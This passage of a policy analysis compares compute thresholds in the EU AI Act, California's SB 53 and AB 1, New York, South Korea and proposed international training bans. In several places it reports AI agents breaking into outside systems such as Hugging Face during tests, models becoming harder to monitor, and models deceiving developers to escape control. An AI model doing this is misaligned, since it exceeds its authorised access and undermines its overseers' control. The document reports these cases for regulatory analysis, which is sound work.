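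The rule doesn't close that gap completely. If the second company spends only 2 × 10^24 operations, the combined total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification falls short of one third, so on the compute indicator alone the company isn't the provider of a new model. Birch's original developer doesn't have to count an unrelated company's work. The model could therefore pass 10^25 without anyone having to notify the Commission, unless the Commission found that even this smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

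### The extra duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four main duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises:

- Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it behave dangerously.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, including risks that come from developing the model.
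- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

These duties are broad, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more specific measures. A developer that signs it writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages systemic risk. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that the developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. The people in these roles must have enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the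 job.

Following the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it meets its duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. If a company signs the Code, the Commission focuses on checking that it keeps its commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting a fine.

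### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission had no power to enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, test models itself and order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

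The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, so the classification already affects what officials ask. More than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, got requests, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The Commission did not publish the full list.

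The Commission soon had specific incidents to ask about, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests over the summer. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

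A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

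Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The article on Huxiu argues that this exclusion leaves a gap for unreleased models, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

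The Commission's guidelines support a wider reading. They treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run and call for risk management throughout that life. They also count some internal uses as putting a model on the market, for example if a company needs the model to provide a service to others. But the exclusion is in the Act itself, and the guidelines can't override it. Which reading is right matters for the argument that compute thresholds allow precautions during training. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins, but if the safety duties start only at release, the early notice doesn't lead to any enforceable precautions before then.

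By late November, the Commission still appeared to be gathering information. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers asked EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act. Under the Act, tests of models, removal from the market and fines could follow the Commission's information requests. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including compute figures. Until it does, a false estimate just below 10^25 could keep a model out of the Commission's view.

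Outsiders can see little of how the presumption is working. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, with protection for trade secrets, but doesn't require it to publish notices or successful rebuttals. Press coverage of these first months of enforcement concerns requests for information, not designations or rebuttals.

### Changing the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under powers granted by an existing law. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block such an act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add benchmarks or other indicators. The Commission could raise or lower the threshold, unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act.

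How the threshold should change depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, it should rise as the leading developers use more compute, but if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve. Article 51 lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for an update but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold.

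*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 still contains the 10^25 figure.

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has researched how to classify general-purpose models, and the Commission has said it will draw on that work for further guidance. The Centre also assembled a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on classification. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission called compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities and said it would keep looking for other measures that smaller companies could apply easily.

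## A threshold combined with revenue: California and the states that followed

Biden's order and the EU AI Act apply their thresholds to any developer that trains a large enough model, regardless of the developer's finances. American states have combined the compute threshold with a financial test, such as the cost of the training run or the developer's revenue. A rule that combines tests this way is a compound trigger.

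A law can combine a compute test with a money test in several ways. If a model must meet both, adding the money test can only remove developers from the law's scope, which reduces over-inclusion (covering models that pose little risk) but can't reduce under-inclusion (missing models that pose a lot). If meeting either test is enough, adding a test brings in more models. A law can also impose light duties on developers who meet only the compute test and heavier duties on those who meet both. California's legislature tried all three designs in less than two years.

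### The changing definition in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety plans before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to have outside auditors check their safeguards. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. These duties were much heavier than reporting, so it mattered a lot which models the bill covered.

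The first version covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. The performance test accounted for improving algorithms, since it would still have covered a model that matched the large ones with a tenth of the compute. But a developer can only guess at benchmark scores before training, and experts might disagree about which benchmarks to use. The test would also have covered smaller and cheaper models as methods improved.

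Start-ups and investors campaigned against the bill, and by the summer Wiener had amended it so that a covered model had to both take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost was based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

On the 16-bit H100 assumptions used earlier, 10^26 operations cost $140 million, so a model that just passed the compute test would also pass the $100 million cost test. On Jack Clark's 8-bit assumptions, the same number of operations costs $69 million, and the bill would not cover the model. If the price per chip-hour fell from $2 to $1, a developer using 16-bit arithmetic would need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the dollar figure would increasingly have determined which models the bill covered. That would have kept the threshold from applying to smaller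 and smaller companies, but it would also have exempted more capable models each year.

The final bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer kept its responsibilities for the modified version. Wiener added the $10 million test in August to reassure start-ups that build on open models, but it would have made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million on the same H100 assumptions.

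In the California Legislature's later drafts, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition by regulation starting in 2027. It could have changed the compute figures, but the $100 million cost test would have stayed in the statute.

### Newsom's objection to model size

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote in his veto message that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

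This objection is that the bill left out models it should have covered, and Wiener's summer amendments had made that problem worse. They excluded models that matched the large ones with less compute, as well as models above 10^26 operations that cost $100 million or less to train. The final bill did not cover a model trained with 10^24 operations on biological data, and the first version would have covered it only if it performed like a large general model on ordinary benchmarks. Biden's order had at least tried to cover such models, with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models.

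Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster to act. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a July draft of Wiener's next bill, quotes Newsom's demand for a solution based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 has the same 10^26 threshold and no separate rule for small specialised models, so it doesn't address his objection about size. The weight of the duties changed most.

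### How SB 53 acquired a revenue test

The July draft defined "large developers" by compute alone. Anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a safety protocol and reports on their models. To spare small start-ups, the committee proposed adding an annual revenue threshold of $100 million.

By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a second analysis, also titled *SB 53*, that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. They had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

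They also changed what the compute figure does. In the July version, it determined only which companies were covered. Once a company had trained one model above 10^26 operations, the reporting duties extended to its other foundation models, although it could leave some of them out of its safety protocol by explaining why they posed no material catastrophic risk. In the final law, the figure also determines which models are covered. A company that has trained ten models above the threshold has no duty to publish anything about an eleventh trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The July version dealt better with the small, dangerous model Newsom had described, at least when a leading laboratory built it.

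### The three definitions in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains three definitions, each of which depends on the one before.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic data, but the EU's rules count it.

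A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. The threshold counts computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", so a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, long before its total passes the threshold.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small frontier developer therefore counts as large if it is owned by a corporation with revenue above that amount. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $300 million in 2025 to $600 million in 2026 becomes large on January 1, 2027, even if it has trained no new models.

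| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None required | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
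| Use of models inside the company | None required | Send the state regular summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No addition |
| Public statements | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |
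| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous reporting channel |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

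SB 53 only requires developers to describe whether and how they assess and reduce these risks, according to the committee's September analysis. It sets no standard that a model must meet. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it decides what the framework contains.

The whistleblower rules apply to more models than the rest of the law. They protect a frontier developer's safety staff when they report a danger from any of its foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore report concerns about one of these smaller models to the Attorney General, even though the company would have no duty to report an incident involving it.

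### Penalties

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The European Commission could fine the same company up to €15 million.

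The law sets no civil penalty for a smaller frontier developer that breaks these rules. Such a developer must still publish its basic report and disclose incidents, but the only enforcement the law provides against it is a lawsuit over retaliation against whistleblowers. In practice, compute alone triggers duties, but a developer risks a fine only if it also meets the revenue threshold.

A company that crosses both thresholds may still not have to report a serious failure to the state. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if somebody is killed or injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE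 Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face met any of these conditions.

### A company that fine-tunes an open frontier model

Suppose a developer openly releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a hospital-software company fine-tunes it with another 10^23, which costs about $140,000. The modified model is a frontier model, because the law counts the original training run as well as the fine-tuning. Whether the company is a frontier developer is less clear.

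The definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On a literal reading, the company would have to use more than 10^26 operations itself, and it has used a thousandth of that. But the definition also refers to the rule for counting a model's compute, which includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. A lawyer could argue that the compute from the original run counts toward the company's total.

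The narrow reading seems better. Under the wide one, the words about the person's own use would have almost no effect, and anyone who fine-tuned a large open model on a single chip would be a frontier developer. The legislature also said in the law that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

The ambiguity matters more because the revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. If a court chose the wide reading, a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales that spent $140,000 on fine-tuning would become a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The hospital-software company, with $20 million in sales, would only have to provide the basic report.

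The laws treat the same work differently, as the results for three sizes of modification show. In each case, the original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

| Compute added by the second company | Approximate cost | SB 1047 (vetoed): responsible for a new covered model? | EU guidelines: more than a third of the original? | SB 53, narrow reading: frontier developer? | SB 53, wide reading: frontier developer? |
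|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $140,000 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | $56 million | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | $168 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The narrow reading also has a gap. If one company openly releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer and neither has the duties of one. The EU's one-third rule would cover the second company, because it added 83 percent of the original training compute.

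### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had settled on its revenue test. That version resembled SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if the computing cost more than $5 million. The Act's main duties applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

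The distillation rule covered a case that SB 53 leaves out. A small model distilled from a very large one may inherit some of its abilities, even if training it takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. New York would have treated the small model as a frontier model because it was made by distillation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amended Act replaces the tests based on training costs with California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Its reporting deadline and penalties still differ from those in SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

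The switch from cost to revenue changed which facts a regulator has to check. A training run's cost depends on confidential details, such as utilisation and failed runs, and on a market price for computing that the developer would have estimated. A company's accountants already calculate its revenue each year, and listed companies publish it. But revenue measures sales, so a laboratory that trains a very expensive model and sells little can fall into the lighter tier.

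Illinois followed with its own law in 2026. AEI groups it with the California and New York laws because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument supports light duties for large developers more than it supports any particular definition of "large".

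### The yearly review of California's definitions

California's lawmakers expected their definitions to age. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change any of the three definitions. The department has to consider five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
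- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three criteria favour compute over most alternatives. A capability test, for example, does badly on all three because it requires a trained model, expert judgement and access that the developer controls. None of the five criteria directly concerns how well a test predicts harm, although the department must also keep the definitions in line with the scientific literature. Revenue is easy to verify, but a company starting a training run in 2026 can't know whether its revenue that year will make it a large developer in 2027.

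Under the first criterion, if Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must follow it to the extent that it fits the purposes of California's law. A federal statute with the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore be a reason to keep California's threshold unchanged.

The California Department of Technology can only advise. The July 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but adding poorer developers or those well behind the frontier would still have required a new law. The final version leaves every change to the legislature, so California's threshold is harder to change than the European one, which the Commission can change itself. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited the public to comment on the definitions until June 1, 2026.

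The law also directs the department to aim for a definition of a frontier model that applies to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the leading models now take around 10^27 operations to train, as David Sacks says, that aim suggests a higher threshold. But the legislature recognised in the same law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

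### The November 2026 report and AB 1

Newsom reopened the question before the department reported, because of events over the summer of 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he issued in September, refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI and to AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. He asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws.

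The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its main recommendations, as the Governor of California announced them, include independent testing throughout a model's development and state powers to shut models down in an emergency and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. They don't include a new compute threshold, but one is that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. If lawmakers took that literally, the lowest tier of duties would apply to every developer, whatever its size, and a compute threshold would matter only for the higher tiers.

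Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. The bill would amend SB 53's compute and revenue tests. It would lower the compute threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB*, a blogger's review of the bill's text (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, regardless of its revenue.

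The lower compute threshold would bring many more developers into the first tier. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used well over 10^25 operations. The money test would then matter more in separating leading laboratories from the rest. A developer that trained one model for $14 million and spent little else on research would have the lighter duties. A laboratory with a billion-dollar research budget and no sales, which SB 53 leaves in its lower tier, would move to the upper one. A supermarket chain that only fine-tuned an open model would not be large under AB 1, no matter how a court read the rest of the definition.

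AB 1 would also impose many more duties on developers in both tiers. Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of an incident would expand to cover the kind of loss of control seen over the summer. Large developers would have to accept evaluators chosen by the state and embedded in the company. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, could issue emergency orders.

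This reverses the compromise that got SB 53 passed, in which lawmakers accepted a narrow law with light duties. Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should bring only light duties would support a lower threshold only if the first tier stayed undemanding. A company with a single 10^25 model could probably manage an incident report within 24 hours, since incidents should be rare. A risk assessment before each internal use of a new model is a more regular burden, and how heavy it is will depend on how thorough the state expects it to be.

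With a threshold of 10^25, California would use the same figure as the EU, but a model could still exceed the threshold under only one set of rules. Birch, the invented model from the previous section, would total 1.02 × 10^25 operations under the European rules, which count private synthetic data, and 9.0 × 10^24 without that data. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's method of counting, which doesn't mention synthetic data, Birch's developer could plausibly conclude that the model exceeds the EU's threshold but isn't a frontier model in California.

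Another bill from the same day, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would limit how developers use compute. Mowshowitz describes a cap on the share of computing power a company could devote to AI research and development, which the state could adjust over time. California's Attorney General is a sponsor of both bills. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature's session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due on January 1.

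## Compute thresholds in other countries and in proposed treaties

Outside the United States and the European Union, South Korea's AI Basic Act is the clearest example of a compute threshold in national law. The Act took effect on January 22, 2026, a day after the president signed its enforcement decree (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*). The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 cumulative training operations. Officials chose the figure partly because of the American 10^26 standard.

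### South Korea's three conditions

In Korea, passing the threshold isn't enough to bring a system under the safety duties. The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists three conditions in its comments on a draft rule, and a system must meet all of them:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
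- It risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Like the cost test in SB 1047, the two extra conditions in Korea's law can only narrow its scope. They also make the law less predictable, because a developer can calculate its compute before training but has no formula for the other two conditions. Compute is only one of three conditions in Korea, whereas in the EU the compute figure creates a presumption that the developer has to rebut.

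*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. But Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released eleven months earlier, took more than 10^26 operations to train. Either officials did not accept such estimates or they thought Grok 3 failed another condition. If the leading models now take around 10^27 operations, as David Sacks says, they meet the compute condition, and whether the law covers any of them depends on the two vaguer conditions.

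The company responsible for a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The draft rule, which the ministry had out for comment in August 2026, would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The company would then have 7 days from its first report to describe its immediate response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat.

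Under the draft, the total includes all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but a company may leave out computation that did not materially improve the system's performance. The draft doesn't define a material improvement.

In Korea, a company that brings somebody else's AI within the law by substantially modifying it would take on all the duties. This would close the gap that California's SB 53 leaves when two companies pass 10^26 operations only by combining their work, because the second company could be responsible for the result. The Business Software Alliance objects that the second company would have to assess risks from the original training, about which it may know very little, while the original developer would have no duties. It asks the ministry to limit the second company's duties to its own changes, as the EU does.

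The request is reasonable, especially for models near the threshold. Adding 5 × 10^25 operations costs about $70 million on the H100 assumptions used earlier, so a company doing that can probably afford a safety team. But if the original model took 9.99 × 10^25 operations, another company could reach the threshold with $140,000 of fine-tuning. Whether that company then had to assess the whole model would depend on the meaning of "substantially", which the draft doesn't define either.

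### Light enforcement and a possible revision

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry makes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, points out that companies' duties under the law still apply during this period. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company risks one only if it ignores an order to correct a violation.

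Passing the threshold does not give the Korean government access to a model before release either. Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after release, and the country had no legal channel for receiving a model earlier (Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026)).

The threshold may not last in its present form. In March 2026, the ministry set up a group to review the Act. The Business Software Alliance, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test and whether the duties should apply to models or to the systems that companies build on them. One model can be part of hundreds of systems, all with the same training compute but with very different potential for harm.

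In August, ten Korean legislators proposed a bill that would let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety, as Ahn (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Depending on how the final law defines those models, Korea could gain a power like the European Commission's to designate a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

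### Countries that use other triggers

The United Kingdom has considered a compute threshold but has not adopted one. In its 2024 response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government of the time suggested that future duties for highly capable general-purpose models could depend on a combination of training compute and capability tests. In December 2026, *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"* (Jin, 2026) reported that Britain had ruled out an AI law of its own, amid concern that such a law would only cut off its access to the most advanced models. Britain relies on existing regulators and on its AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies provide. According to Money Today, the institute tested an OpenAI model before release on a simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the attack, which would take an expert about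 20 hours, in two of ten attempts. Korea has a compute threshold but no such early access to models.

China's main rules for generative AI depend on how a company offers a service. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These requirements can therefore cover a small model behind a popular chatbot but not a very large model used only for research inside a laboratory.

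The AI policies described here from Japan, India and Canada set no training-compute threshold. Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI research and use asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines, so it has less need for a precise boundary. India's *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering the public "under-tested" or unreliable models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act focused on "high-impact" systems, which the government planned to define largely by their uses, such as hiring. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

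Australia may face the choice next. On November 10, 2026, its government announced plans for six duties on frontier AI companies, which it defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). The plan includes a new regulator and outside evaluation of models. It is a response to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The government has not yet decided exactly which companies the duties will cover, according to Kim (*프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, 2026).

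International codes have also avoided numerical thresholds. The G7 countries published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his order. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI, and leaves each organisation to judge whether its systems qualify. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" but setting no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Vague definitions cause fewer problems in a voluntary code because nobody can be fined for interpreting them differently.

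### Treaty proposals that forbid training

Some researchers want governments to agree on a compute threshold above which nobody may train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four contain thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). The other four concentrate on verification and do not specify a threshold.

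| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 (monitoring) | Monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Ban above 10^19 operations per second, licence above 10^17 |
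| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Ban above 10^20 operations per second, licence above 10^18 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal is less definite than the table suggests. They mention 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling. Crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny", although the paper's overall aim is to stop training above a threshold.

The lowest ban, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would affect small models. It would rule out another training run like Qwen3-8B's, which took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. Under the two highest bans, a developer with a licence could still train a model with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

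The cluster limits reinforce the limits on total compute. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster running at the maximum speed Miotti and colleagues would allow would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, and sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to perform 10^24.

### Why a ban needs different reasoning

A report costs a developer little, so a government can reasonably require one even when the chance of danger is very small. A ban costs everything the model would have been worth. Let *p* be the probability that a training run leads to a catastrophe and *L* the harm it would do. Banning the run is worthwhile if

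*p* × *L* > the value of the run.

If a report reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fraction *r*, requiring one is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *L* > the cost of the report.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the run is worth $1 billion, and a report costs $100,000 and reduces the risk by 1 percent. The ban is then justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, and the report if it is above 1 in a million. If risk grows with compute, the reporting threshold should therefore be lower than the ban threshold. The three proposals with two thresholds follow this pattern, and each sets the lower one at a hundredth of its ban threshold.

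Yet two of the proposed bans would apply below 10^26, the threshold at which California requires only reports and disclosure. Their supporters think the possible harm, *L*, is much larger, up to human extinction, so that even a tiny probability, *p*, justifies a ban. Someone who thinks that current methods can't produce such a catastrophe will find the same ban absurdly restrictive. The disagreement is mostly about *p* and *L*, and measuring compute more accurately would not settle it.

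A ban also needs a safety margin. Officials can lower a reporting threshold once they find it is too high, but a ban set too high may fail irreversibly. Suppose experts think danger begins at 10^26 operations with today's methods, better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, and governments revise the treaty every two years. The limit should then be four times lower. If post-training can add as much capability as a 20-fold increase in training compute, the top of Heim and Koessler's range, the limit should be another 20 times lower, at about 1.25 × 10^24. These numbers are illustrative, but someone could arrive at a ban near 10^24 this way without believing that today's models of that size are dangerous.

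Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to capability tests as the trigger, partly because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would instead use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, a panel of experts could lower it.

### The lowest ban that inspectors could enforce

A reporting rule can work fairly well if most companies are honest. A ban gives companies and governments that want a forbidden model a strong reason to hide their chips, so its threshold also has to be high enough for others to detect violations.

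Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what happens at known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as the threshold falls. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A 1,000-chip facility has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

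At 40 percent utilisation, the container would reach 10^24 operations in about ten months. The facility with 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 in a month but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. Satellites could therefore provide much of the enforcement for the bans with the highest thresholds, but Scher and colleagues' ban would require tracking nearly every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

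The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if they were deliberately hidden.

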